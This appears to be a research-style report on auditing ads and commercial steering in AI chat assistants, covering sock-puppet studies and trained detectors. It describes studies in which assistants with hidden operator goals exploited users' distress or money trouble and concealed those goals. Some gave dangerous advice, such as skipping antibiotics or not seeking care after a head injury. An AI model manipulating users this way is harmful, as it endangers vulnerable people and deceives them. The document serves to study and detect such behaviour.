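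Random assignment shows that the treatment caused a difference, but it doesn't identify who was responsible. In another experiment, Datta and colleagues set the gender on Google's settings page to male for half of 1,000 browsers and to female for the other half. Ads for a coaching service that promoted jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the advertiser had asked for men, Google's software had learned to favour them, or other advertisers had outbid the service for women.

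### Testing as an advertiser

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues investigated causes like these in 2019 by buying Facebook ads themselves. They ran job ads at the same time with the same targeting, budget and bidding strategy, so those settings could not explain any difference in who received the ads. Facebook's reports showed that ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was about 85% women, while ads for lumber jobs reached one that was about 90% men.

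The researchers also made versions of some ads with almost transparent images, which looked blank to people but could still be read by software. Facebook delivered these with much the same skew as the visible versions. Users couldn't have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been using the images to predict who would be interested.

Competition between advertisers also affected who saw an ad. Women were more expensive to reach, so an ad with a very small budget went to more men, even though its advertiser had expressed no preference. If distressed users were cheaper to reach, an ad system could come to favour them in the same way, without anyone intending it.

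An auditor who bought ads in ChatGPT would learn less, because OpenAI doesn't plan to report individual prompts, let alone users' moods. The auditor could partly get around this limit by also running sock puppets that might see the ads. If an ad didn't appear, the auditor could at least check whether it was still active and had money left.

Advertisers' context hints would be an obvious thing to vary. In *CHO-Bench*, Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) simulated the hints' effect by adding them to one ad at a time, leaving its competitors unchanged, and having four models rank the ads. Depending on the dataset, the hints moved an ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. The models stood in for OpenAI's ranking system, which may respond differently, and the gains would probably shrink if competitors also used hints.

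If hints have a similar effect in ChatGPT, an auditor could run the same ad with two different hints, one neutral and one mentioning people who dread being alone, and compare the results. But real people would also see the ads, so the auditor might end up targeting lonely users while testing whether such targeting is possible.

### What Lurie and colleagues found in ChatGPT

The main sock-puppet study of ChatGPT's ads is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers created 91 accounts, using neighbourhood characteristics to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations, and the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

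That is about one ad per 35 conversations. If each account had used all the prompts equally often, it would have used each one about four times.

Retailers and information companies together accounted for roughly 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a specific product, and all were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers. Some ads were only loosely related to the prompt. According to Zhang and colleagues, who reused the data, the question "How can I build muscle?" brought up ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. Ads for HelloFresh, which sells meal kits, appeared beside questions about fitness and nutrition as well as recipes. Most prompts attracted ads from one brand or none, and only 109 attracted ads from two or more.

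The main finding was that accounts representing lower-income people were more likely to see ads, whatever their race. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98.

This small effect compounds as income rises. Suppose an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 gets ads in 4% of its conversations, which is odds of 4 to 96, or 0.042. At $41,000, the rate would be 3.9%. At $90,000, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.98 fifty times and fallen to 0.015, a rate of about 1.5%. The account from the poorer neighbourhood would get ads more than two and a half times as often.

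Even rounding matters over a gap this wide. A ratio reported as 0.98 could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so the rate at an income of $90,000 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 1.9%. The calculation also assumes that an extra $1,000 has the same effect on the odds at every income, which may not be true.

The large number of conversations makes the result look more certain than it is. Income varied only between accounts, so the number of accounts limits what the study can establish about income. If a few accounts got unusually many ads for some unrelated reason, thousands more conversations from those accounts would not correct for it. Lurie and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and ads, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question.

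### Why poorer accounts might see more ads

The study does not establish why the pattern arose. According to Communicate Online, advertisers may have targeted certain audiences, the system may have assigned different commercial values to different audiences, or the accounts' conversations may have differed in ways that affected the ads.

The first two could look identical to a user. A discount retailer might choose to advertise in poorer areas, or OpenAI's software might learn that people there click more often on its ads. The list of advertisers could help researchers tell these apart. If a few companies' campaigns caused the pattern, it should disappear when researchers exclude those companies. If the software favours poorer areas in general, the pattern should appear across many unrelated advertisers.

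A single advertiser, the financial comparison site BestMoney, accounted for 13.56% of all ChatGPT ads in a separate study by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

An audit's results can also depend on how it represents income. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a sock-puppet audit of TikTok's ads, used device price as a sign of income, whereas Lurie and colleagues used neighbourhoods. An ad system might respond to one of these signals and not the other. Both studies could measure only the effect of a signal that tends to go with being poor, not the effect of being poor itself.

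The same caution applies to inferring that the ads target vulnerability. People in poorer neighbourhoods are more likely to be in money trouble, so the finding is a reason to look further. However, the accounts represented places with different average incomes, and Communicate Online mentions no test of how users felt or whether they had disclosed a problem. A system that shows more ads to people in poorer areas regardless of their mood could produce the same pattern. To detect whether a system targets people when they are upset, an audit would have to vary the accounts' messages.

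### How often ads appear

Most other figures on ChatGPT's ads come from marketing companies, whose methods are closer to scraping audits. The companies send many prompts and count the ads, without comparing different kinds of users.

Search Engine Land reported an early sample of more than 1,500 prompts in which simple signs of commercial intent, such as the words "best" and "new", seemed to trigger ads, rather than "nuanced emotional language". This is one of the few published observations about emotion in ChatGPT's ads, but it is weak evidence because the example prompts were about buying phones and desks and contained little emotion. Some ads also appeared only on the third or fourth repetition of a prompt, so an auditor who tried each prompt once would have missed them.

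Later studies found many more ads than Lurie and colleagues did. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses and found ads in about 13%, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads in 25.94% of responses to 50,006 commercial prompts. These figures don't conflict, because the studies used different prompts and the number of advertisers grew quickly during the year.

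These rates largely determine how big an audit needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group sees a third fewer ads than another, an auditor needs about 3,800 conversations per group if the normal rate is 3%, or about 350 if it is 26%. Both figures assume that the conversations are independent, and conversations from the same account usually aren't, so real audits need more. Testing only prompts that often attract ads would require fewer conversations, but the auditor would learn little about the personal conversations in which ads are rare.

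SE Ranking also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Some commercial questions about healthcare, such as which electric toothbrush is best, are not sensitive, so this result does not show that OpenAI's filter failed.

About one ad in seven had no topical connection to the prompt, and in the Relationships category more than half had none. Perhaps few advertisers wanted to appear there, so the system used whatever ads it had. Or it may have chosen some ads based on the account's history instead of the prompt. SE Ranking's design can't distinguish these explanations, but a sock-puppet audit could, by sending the same prompt from accounts with different histories. An auditor who dismissed off-topic ads as errors could miss a personal loan ad shown beside a question about a break-up because the user had asked about overdue rent the week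 before.

Any of these figures can also go out of date within months, because OpenAI often changes its ad rules.

### Sock puppets run by AI agents

Most sock puppets follow fixed rules, such as visiting certain sites or liking every video with a particular hashtag. Some recent audits instead use language models to decide what the simulated user does, so auditors can run many accounts that react to what they see.

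In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) deployed 1,120 agents on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. They randomly divided the accounts among a baseline and three variations, which changed only the age, gender or location visible to X. An agent could ignore a post, like it, read its replies or follow its author, but never posted anything. Together the accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

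The purpose of this design is to separate who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. In an ordinary comparison of older and younger users, the older ones also click on different things, so a difference in their feeds could come from either. Morosini and colleagues instead measured:

effect of a signal = average outcome with signal s₁ and behaviour π − average outcome with signal s₀ and behaviour π

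For example, s₁ and s₀ might be profiles aged 55 and 25, and the outcome might be the share of toxic posts in the feed. Both groups use the same persona instructions, π.

Averaged over all the personas, changing the age, gender or location had little effect. But within individual personas, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, and some went in opposite directions, so the same change could increase a type of content for one kind of user and reduce it for another. An audit of ads could have the same problem. If distress led to more ads for students and fewer for retired people, the average effect might be close to zero even though distress affected both groups.

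For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in two phases. In the first, each account spent a day searching for videos on an assigned topic to establish an interest in it. In the second, which lasted nine or fifteen days, each account watched its recommended feed and reacted in character while the researchers recorded how the feed changed.

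A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each video suited the simulated user. The researchers first checked it on 350 videos they had labelled by hand. It identified the polarising topics correctly at least 95% of the time, and a video's stance on them at least 90% of the time. The main practical reason for automating this step is that the accounts saw more than 80,000 different videos, far too many for people to label. But at that scale even a low error rate means thousands of mistakes. If the model misjudged some kinds of video more often than others, its errors could also push the feeds in a particular direction.

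Pecher and colleagues also mention their earlier audit of disclosed and undisclosed commercial content on TikTok, which found that this content matched minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal ads matched adults' interests. An audit of ChatGPT that counts only labelled ad cards could similarly miss steering within the answers themselves.

### What automation loses in a chat

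Language models have biases, so an agent playing a widow may behave like a stereotype of one. Morosini and colleagues argue that these biases largely cancel out because the same agent controls both accounts in a comparison. This helps keep the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the result applies to real widows, who may write shorter messages, change the subject or leave the most important fact until last.

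Separating signals from behaviour is harder in a chat than on a social media profile. On X, an auditor can change a profile's age without changing the user's behaviour. In ChatGPT, the main evidence of distress is what the user writes, so the signal is part of the behaviour. The closest equivalent is a matched control that omits only the sentence revealing the distress.

Agents make it difficult to keep a distressed conversation and a calm one on the same subject for long. ChatGPT will answer a distressed message differently from a calm one, and an agent will then reply to that answer. After a few turns the two conversations may be about different things, and a difference in ads could come from the subject instead of the mood. Fixed scripts stay matched, but a scripted message can read oddly when it doesn't fit the answer before it. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents build up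 each account's history, much as Pecher and colleagues did in their first phase, and then use fixed messages while the auditor counts ads.

Test accounts run by agents or scripts have no real past, so to study people who do, researchers can ask users to share the ads they receive. *When Ads Become Profiles*, by Chen, Tag and colleagues, examined 435,000 Facebook ads shown to 891 Australians and found that gambling ads went disproportionately to socioeconomically vulnerable groups. Such a study captures the effects of real debts, purchases and customer lists, but the groups differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the cause. It would also be harder to repeat with ChatGPT, because researchers can learn little from an ad without the conversation beside it, and the people whose conversations matter most would have to share what they wrote about a death or an unpaid bill.

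## Can exploitation of a user's distress be detected from the conversation alone?

Exploitation can be detected from the conversation to some extent. In the main study of this question, software trained on labelled examples judged from the text whether an assistant had used a customer's situation, such as distress or money trouble, to push an option. It was right about four times in five, but it was much worse at judging whether the business behind the assistant had asked for the push. If exploitation is rare in ordinary use, most of the replies that such software flags will not be exploitative.

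Outside auditors often have only the conversation. If the widow complains to a regulator, she can hand over her messages and the assistant's replies, but not the operator's instructions. A transcript is most useful for detecting answer steering. It is much less useful for determining whether a hotel ad with fixed text appeared because she was upset, since everyone shown the ad would see the same words.

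### Setting an assistant against its own advice

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested company chat assistants that had a hidden operator goal. Their method, Goal-Anchored Probing (GAP), works as follows:

1. The researchers write an everyday decision with two options. In one scenario, an airline customer can take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher.
2. They ask the model 20 times which option it would choose, with no commercial goal. They keep the scenario only if at least 12 answers are clear and at least 80% of those agree.
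3. They make the other option the operator goal. If the model prefers the refund, the operator wants the customer to take the voucher.
4. They write the customer's message in two versions that differ by one sentence. One customer says that money is extremely tight, and the matched control says that money is not an issue.
5. They collect replies to both versions, with and without the goal, and label each one.

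In the airline scenario, the model chose the refund all 20 times before it had the voucher as its goal. Once it had that goal, it recommended the voucher to the poorer customer "considering how tight things are right now", although the refund was worth almost three times as much.

Steps 2 and 3 make the instruction's effect easy to see, because without the instruction the model would have recommended something else. They also mean that every goal in the study conflicted with the model's own advice. Many real operator goals don't conflict with it. For example, a hotel chain may want its assistant to recommend a room that suits the guest.

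Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 scenarios in 12 areas of life, including health, insurance, housing and travel. Each customer disclosed distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to talk to. The operator's instructions came in five versions. One had no goal and one stated the goal plainly. The others told the model to conceal the goal, presented it as company policy, or offered points for success. Fifteen models replied twice to each combination, producing 619,600 replies.

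Two other language models marked which replies pushed the operator's option and which of those pushes were exploitative. Sympathy didn't count as exploitation, and neither did using the user's situation to argue against the operator's option. Two people also labelled 300 replies. They agreed on 252, and the models' joint label matched theirs on 96% of those.

### The difference-in-differences

An assistant that presses everyone equally hard isn't targeting vulnerable people. To isolate targeting, Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences, which is the change in one group minus the change in a matched group:

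targeting effect = (V with goal − V without goal) − (C with goal − C without goal)

V is the share of replies that exploit the disclosed situation when the customer discloses a vulnerability, and C is the same share for the matched control. Suppose, with invented rates, that an assistant behaves like this:

| Customer's message | Exploits the situation, no goal | Exploits the situation, with goal | Change |
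|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 4% | 24% | +20 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 11% | +8 points |

The targeting effect is 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the first row would overstate it as 20 points, because 8 of those points also appear among customers with no money worries. Comparing only the rates with a goal would overstate it as 13 points, because the two groups already differed by 1 point without a goal.

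An assistant can exploit the situation of someone who is comfortably off by saying, for example, "Since money isn't an issue, go for the premium room." The measure therefore compares two ways of using personal information against a customer. It can be zero even if the assistant exploits lonely people, as long as it makes equal use of other customers' friends and families.

### Which models used distress

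Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal, and 12 did so using distress or money trouble that users had disclosed. Among the nine open-weight models, the share of replies that pushed the operator's option rose from 13.9% with no goal to 54.1% with a plainly stated one, and to 69.3% when the instructions offered points for success. Three Google Gemini models complied with the plain instruction in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

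With the plain instruction, the pooled targeting effect in the open models was 6.7 percentage points for distress (95% CI 5.2 to 8.2) and 10.4 points for money trouble (95% CI 8.3 to 12.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. For customers with little knowledge, the effect was negative (−3.4 points), perhaps because customers who claim to know the subject are easy to flatter.

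The pooled figures combine two kinds of goal. In some scenarios the operator wanted the customer to choose a more expensive or faster option (an upsell), and in the rest it wanted the customer to skip a protective step, such as having a used car inspected. For upsells, the distress effect was 14.5 points and the money effect only 5.7. For skipped protections, distress added 1.7 points and money trouble 12.7. This makes sense, because a lack of money is a natural reason to avoid paying for an inspection but not to buy something more expensive. Advertising mostly tries to sell people things, so the upsell figures are more relevant to it, and they suggest that a customer's distress is more useful to an advertiser than money trouble.

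Some replies were alarming. Gemini-3.6-Flash, which had been told to get customers with a head injury to sleep it off at home, advised an anxious customer to rest in a dark room because they were feeling so overwhelmed. A smaller Gemini model told a waiter who was short of money that the last six days of his antibiotics were mostly an expensive precaution. More generally, the models tended to offer distressed customers emotional relief and to tell customers with money trouble that the cost was a saving or an investment.

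The GPT models varied by generation. GPT-4.1-mini behaved like the open models. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the goal in 31.3% of replies to the plain instruction, but it exploited money trouble less than its matched control, with an effect of −6.7 points. In one example, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay $120 to choose seats, even though the operator had told it to sell seat selection. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. So a model can follow an operator's ordinary instructions without exploiting a user's money trouble, although the study doesn't show what in OpenAI's training made the difference.

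Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model used the customer's circumstances as its argument. Wu and colleagues instead counted how often a model recommended the sponsor's option, and found that most models recommended an expensive flight less often to customers who seemed poor. Both results can be true, because a model could recommend the sponsor's option less often to these customers but use their circumstances as an argument more often. Jiang and colleagues also included the matched control that the payday-loan test lacked.

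### How well trained detectors did

Jiang and colleagues divided the auditor's work into three tasks. The first is to find exploitative pushes among all of an assistant's replies. The second is to distinguish exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk in replies already known to push something. The third, attribution, is to show that a push came from an operator's goal and not from the model's own tendencies.

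Ordinary sales talk was the hardest to separate from exploitation in most tests. Words like "I'd recommend" help identify a sales push, but a reply that exploits someone's money trouble and one that sympathises with it can share nearly all their vocabulary. The best detector on this task was DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled replies. It was right 79% of the time when it read only the assistant's reply and 83% when it also read the customer's message. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would have scored 50%.

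The customer's message helps detect exploitation because the same sentence can be harmless to one person and exploitative to another. "You can spread the cost over twelve months" is routine information for someone with savings, but it may exploit the distress of someone who has just said they can't pay the rent.

The detectors were trained only on replies from open models with a plainly stated goal, yet DeBERTa did slightly better on GPT and Gemini replies than on the open models' replies. Auditors can therefore generate training examples on their own computers, without any company's help. Paraphrasing the replies hardly affected the detectors' performance, even when the researchers banned giveaway phrases such as "given your".

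Language models with no special training did much worse. When asked whether a reply used the customer's situation to push an option, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were right about 62% of the time, and smaller models 52% to 53%. But language models with no special training also produced the labels used as correct answers. Those models were larger than the small judges, were told which option the operator wanted, and assessed the replies sentence by sentence. An auditor might therefore get better results from a model with no special training by giving it a good guess at the operator's goal and a more careful procedure. The strongest current models might also do better, but the researchers didn't test them as judges.

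Real accuracy would probably be lower than 83%. The researchers tested the detectors only on replies whose labels both models agreed on, which removed many of the doubtful cases. The 83% also includes replies to the matched controls, which were easier to classify. Among the open models, the detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes aimed at people with money trouble, who are among the people an auditor most wants to protect, compared with 10.4% of pushes aimed at people who said money was not an issue.

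Detectors also performed worse on a kind of vulnerability that was missing from their training. Performance here is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random exploitative push than to a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on three of the four disclosures scored 73% on the fourth, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering all four. Leaving a whole family of models out of training lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Auditors should therefore put more effort into covering different human troubles than different models. Bereavement wasn't among the four disclosures, so the widow's conversation might be a hard case.

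### Agreeing on what counts

A detector can't be much better than the definition it uses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that read only the conversation, with the aim of warning people during a chat when an assistant was manipulating them. The study compared the model's judgements with those of two researchers on 100 replies.

Smith and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The researchers reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and the model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. They abandoned this approach and had the manipulative assistant report its own tactics to the warning system, which no real operator would arrange.

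This is weaker evidence against detection from text than it looks, because the scheme had 17 tactics and five hidden incentives, and the model had no special training. Jiang and colleagues' task was easier because it asked one narrower question, and their two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.69.

Raters can agree almost perfectly when the question is even narrower. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues asked only whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye used one of a few emotional tactics. On a similar scale, agreement between their two raters was at least 0.91 for every app. The share of replies that used a tactic ranged from 59% on PolyBuzz to zero on Flourish, a gap far too large to come from disagreements over labels. Transcript analysis can therefore work on live commercial products if the behaviour is specific and occurs at a predictable moment.

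Commercial bias is harder to define. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, sent them to 14 models, and had three language models judge the conversations. The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations, but because the prompts were meant to provoke them, this doesn't estimate how often dark patterns occur in normal use. The judges agreed closely with human annotators on harmful content (kappa of at least 0.90), but much less on brand bias (0.44 to 0.49).

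DarkBench defines brand bias as favouring the chatbot's own maker, so it doesn't cover paid recommendations for a hotel or airline. Kran and colleagues also couldn't test the private instructions in commercial chatbots. Of their three judges, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' brand bias most leniently, which is a good reason not to use a company's model to audit that company's chatbots.

### Finding the operator behind the push

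Exploitative steering in a conversation doesn't prove that an operator instructed it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, when the operator had no goal, the open models still steered customers towards the option that later became the goal in 13.9% of replies. To attribute steering to an operator, a detector has to distinguish what the operator caused from what the model does on its own.

Detection was fairly easy when the assistant's goal was plainly stated, with the detectors reaching an AUROC of 94.9% on open models and 93.7% on closed ones. When the operator told the assistant to conceal its goal, AUROC fell to 61.2% on open models and 53.3% on closed ones, the latter barely better than guessing. People didn't do much better. The two human annotators judged 50 pushes from assistants that had either been told to conceal their goal or been given no goal, and were right 56% and 66% of the time.

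Even with concealment, the detectors could tell exploitative pushes from ordinary ones about as well as before, with an AUROC of around 90%. Concealment reduced the share of replies in which the open models pushed from 54.1% to 26.2%. It also removed their targeting of distress, but their targeting of money trouble stayed at 10.2 points. A regulator might therefore be able to establish from a transcript that an assistant had used a man's debts to sell him something, but not whether the company had wanted it to.

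Training detectors on a mixture of plain, concealed and other instructions raised their score on concealed goals in the closed models from 53.3% to 84.3%, and lowered scores elsewhere by less than two points. But the mixture had to include some form of concealment. On the open models, detectors trained on several kinds of instruction without concealment scored 59.5%, while those trained on two other ways of hiding a goal scored 81.7%. An auditor therefore doesn't have to guess an operator's exact method, though knowing it helps.

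Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors work. Simple word counts scored well on attribution, which suggests that an operator's goal affects the wording of a reply. But the researchers' short, uniform instructions might partly explain those differences in wording. Real operators write longer instructions that also cover tone, products and refunds, and a detector could mistake a house style for a sales target.

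### Detecting ads inside answers

Another approach is to look for advertising without assessing the user's emotions. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) collected answers from two AI search engines, Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, and had GPT-4 insert native ads, which are written to look like the material around them, into some of the answers. The better of their two fine-tuned detectors found 97% of the ads in a mixed test set, and 98% of its flags were correct. GPT-4, without special training, found 77% of the ads, and fewer than half of its flags were correct.

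The researchers showed annotators 50 answers that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged as containing ads, without telling them which answers these were. In 26 cases, most of the annotators also thought they saw advertising, although nobody had inserted any. The search engines had apparently picked up promotional language from company websites. Text that reads like an ad is therefore weak evidence that anyone paid for it.

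Advertisers could also change their style to avoid detection. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on open and subtle ads that appealed to reason or emotion. Subtle ads were harder to find. One small detector found 94% of the ads in its original test but only 63% of subtle, rational ones from newer models. The best detector, which labels each word or part of a word, still found about 99%.

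Emotional ads were easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for detecting persuasion that targets users' emotions, but the ads made general emotional appeals, like those in an insurance commercial, and didn't draw on anything a user had disclosed. Both studies also inserted ads into finished answers. Ads from a system such as AdSteer, which adjusts word probabilities while the model writes, might be harder to detect.

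### Why most flags would be wrong

The accuracy figures for exploitation come from tests in which half the replies were exploitative. Real conversations would contain far fewer exploitative replies, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 replies, of which 1% are exploitative, and the detector catches 80% of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 80 exploitative replies and 990 others, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

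| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged replies, or about 7.5%, are exploitative. The share is this low because ordinary replies outnumber exploitative ones 99 to 1, so a 10% false-alarm rate produces most of the flags. For half the flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

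Jiang and colleagues report somewhat better figures than those in this example. In a more realistic set of replies, 9.1% of which were exploitative pushes, their best detector caught 67% of the pushes, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the non-exploitative replies. If that rate held when only 1% of replies were exploitative, about 16% of flags would be correct, and the detector would still miss a third of the exploitative replies.

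Nobody knows the true rate of commercial exploitation, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often the conditions for it arise. The study used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Milder distress is surely more common, and a debt-advice service would see much more of it. But for a general assistant, an exploitation rate of 1% may well be too high. If one reply in 1,000 were exploitative, the detector in the table would flag 8 exploitative replies and 999 ordinary ones.

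Flags are still useful for deciding what to read. An auditor could find 80 exploitative replies by reading only the 1,070 flagged ones, about a tenth of the material. But it would be wrong to publish the number of flags as the number of violations, or to accuse an operator based on a single flag.

### Estimating how common exploitation is

An auditor can sometimes estimate the overall rate without knowing which flags are right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978, to language models that act as judges:

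true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (10.7% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 1%, the correct answer. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the auditor believed that rate to be 9%, the estimate would be 2.4%, and at 11% it would be negative. Checking about 3,500 ordinary replies by hand would still leave the false-alarm rate uncertain by roughly one point either way. The problem is worse with a weaker judge because the denominator is smaller. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

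Pinterest has used language models every day for over a year to measure how common rule-breaking content is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that when violations are rare, false alarms distort the result far more than missed cases do. If one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. The team therefore adjusts its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false alarms, and checks the model's labels against those of human experts.

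The method is better at detecting large differences between operators. If the same detector flags 10.7% of one operator's replies and 17% of another's, the estimated exploitation rates are 1% and 10%, and small errors in the false-alarm rate wouldn't explain the gap. The auditor would need to check that ordinary replies from the two operators trigger false alarms equally often. They might not if one operator sells holidays and the other sells loans, since a lender's assistant has honest reasons to mention a customer's money trouble.

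A low number of flags can mislead too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that language-model judges monitoring working transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the types of defect, and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Those defects weren't manipulation, but a company's own monitor could miss exploitation in the same way. A report of almost no exploitation therefore means very little unless people check what the monitor misses.

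### Longer and real conversations

Jiang and colleagues tested one message and one reply at a time, in English, with invented customers and two options. A real assistant can spread its persuasion over several replies. It might ask a widow about her weekends, sympathise two messages later, and then mention a hotel. Each reply could look harmless to a detector that reads it in isolation.

Researchers have begun to study longer exchanges. *CogManip* (2026) covers 13,000 four-turn conversations, with 13 models and 15 manipulation strategies. Its judges also read the reasoning the models produced before each reply, which an outside auditor would not normally have access to.

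A detector that people could use while chatting works in conditions closer to an auditor's. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used five dark patterns at scripted points. One was brand bias, such as praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews. An open model that had not been trained for the task checked every reply. Its judgments matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment. For each participant, it missed about one of the 10 scripted dark patterns and wrongly flagged four or five of the 18 neutral replies.

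The detector's false-alarm rate was about 25%. If 1% of replies contained a dark pattern, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. Some of the alarms may have been justified, since the chatbot could depart from its script, but human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of the neutral replies they checked. The participants could not replace the software, because 80% of them flagged none of the scripted dark patterns.

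All of these conversations took place in experiments. Conversations from real use are hard to get, and the ones people donate aren't typical. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, but kept only 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. The Character.AI transcripts didn't show how each character had been set up, just as an auditor can't see an operator's instructions.

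Complaints to regulators would be an even more skewed sample, because buyers seldom notice that an assistant is steering them, as Salvi and colleagues found. A detector trained on complaints would therefore learn mostly from obvious attempts and might miss the ones that worked.

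## How would an auditor test whether ads are timed to distress?

An auditor could run simulated conversations that are identical except for a sentence about how the user feels. The auditor would then compare the timing, products and wording of the ads that appear. A convincing test would need thousands of conversations from about a thousand accounts, because most replies carry no ad and conversations from the same account tend to be similar.

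This proposed design combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run all of it on a live assistant. It assumes ChatGPT's labelled ad cards, though most of it would also suit Microsoft's Copilot.

### Scripts that differ in two sentences

Each simulated user sends eight fixed messages about a trip to the coast. Travel suits the test because OpenAI lists it among the main categories of ads it accepts, so some advertisers should be bidding. The user reveals in one sentence whether they want to buy anything, and in another what mood they are in.

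| Group | Sentence about the user | Sentence about the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed, buying | "I've felt desperately low all week." | "I want to book a room for two nights." |
| Calm, buying | "I've felt perfectly steady all week." | "I want to book a room for two nights." |
| Distressed, not buying | "I've felt desperately low all week." | "I want to know how the cliffs formed." |
| Calm, not buying | "I've felt perfectly steady all week." | "I want to know how the cliffs formed." |
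| Happy, buying | "I've felt wonderfully happy all week." | "I want to book a room for two nights." |
| Personal but calm, buying | "I've lived alone for six years and I like it." | "I want to book a room for two nights." |

The distressed and calm groups are part of a factorial design, in which the auditor combines each emotional state with each level of intent to buy. Distress might affect ads only when a user already wants to buy something. Or a distressed user who asks about cliffs might get a hotel ad when a calm one doesn't, which would be more troubling because the distressed user never asked for a place to stay.

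The auditor includes the happy and personal groups to rule out innocent explanations. If happy users also see more ads than calm ones, the system is probably responding to strong feeling in general. If people who calmly mention living alone also see more ads, ads may be easier to match to anyone who gives personal details. Distress is the likely cause only if the distressed group differs from each of the calm, happy and personal groups, which also want to buy.

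Small differences in wording can skew the test. Jiang and colleagues paired "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" with "I feel calm about this and can take my time". That pair works for testing what an assistant says, but the calm sentence also signals to an ad system that the customer is in no hurry to buy. The auditor would also need to avoid triggering OpenAI's other filters. Its policy keeps ads out of conversations that centre on profanity or include questions about drinking, so a distressed user who swears or a happy one who asks about champagne might see no ads for reasons unrelated to mood.

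A single script could also have a quirk that nobody notices, so the auditor should write roughly 20 scripts on different subjects, with several versions of each mood sentence, and run all of them on every account.

### When the ad appears

The auditor puts the sentence about the trip in the second message and the sentence about mood in the third, fourth, fifth or sixth, chosen at random. Matching conversations in the other groups have their own version of the mood sentence in the same position.

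An auditor can vary where the sentence expressing distress appears in a conversation, to separate the effect of distress from that of the conversation's normal course. In a conversation about a trip, ads might become more common by the fifth reply whatever the user says, because the system has more information about the trip by then. If the ads are timed to distress, they should increase soon after the distressed sentence, wherever it appears.

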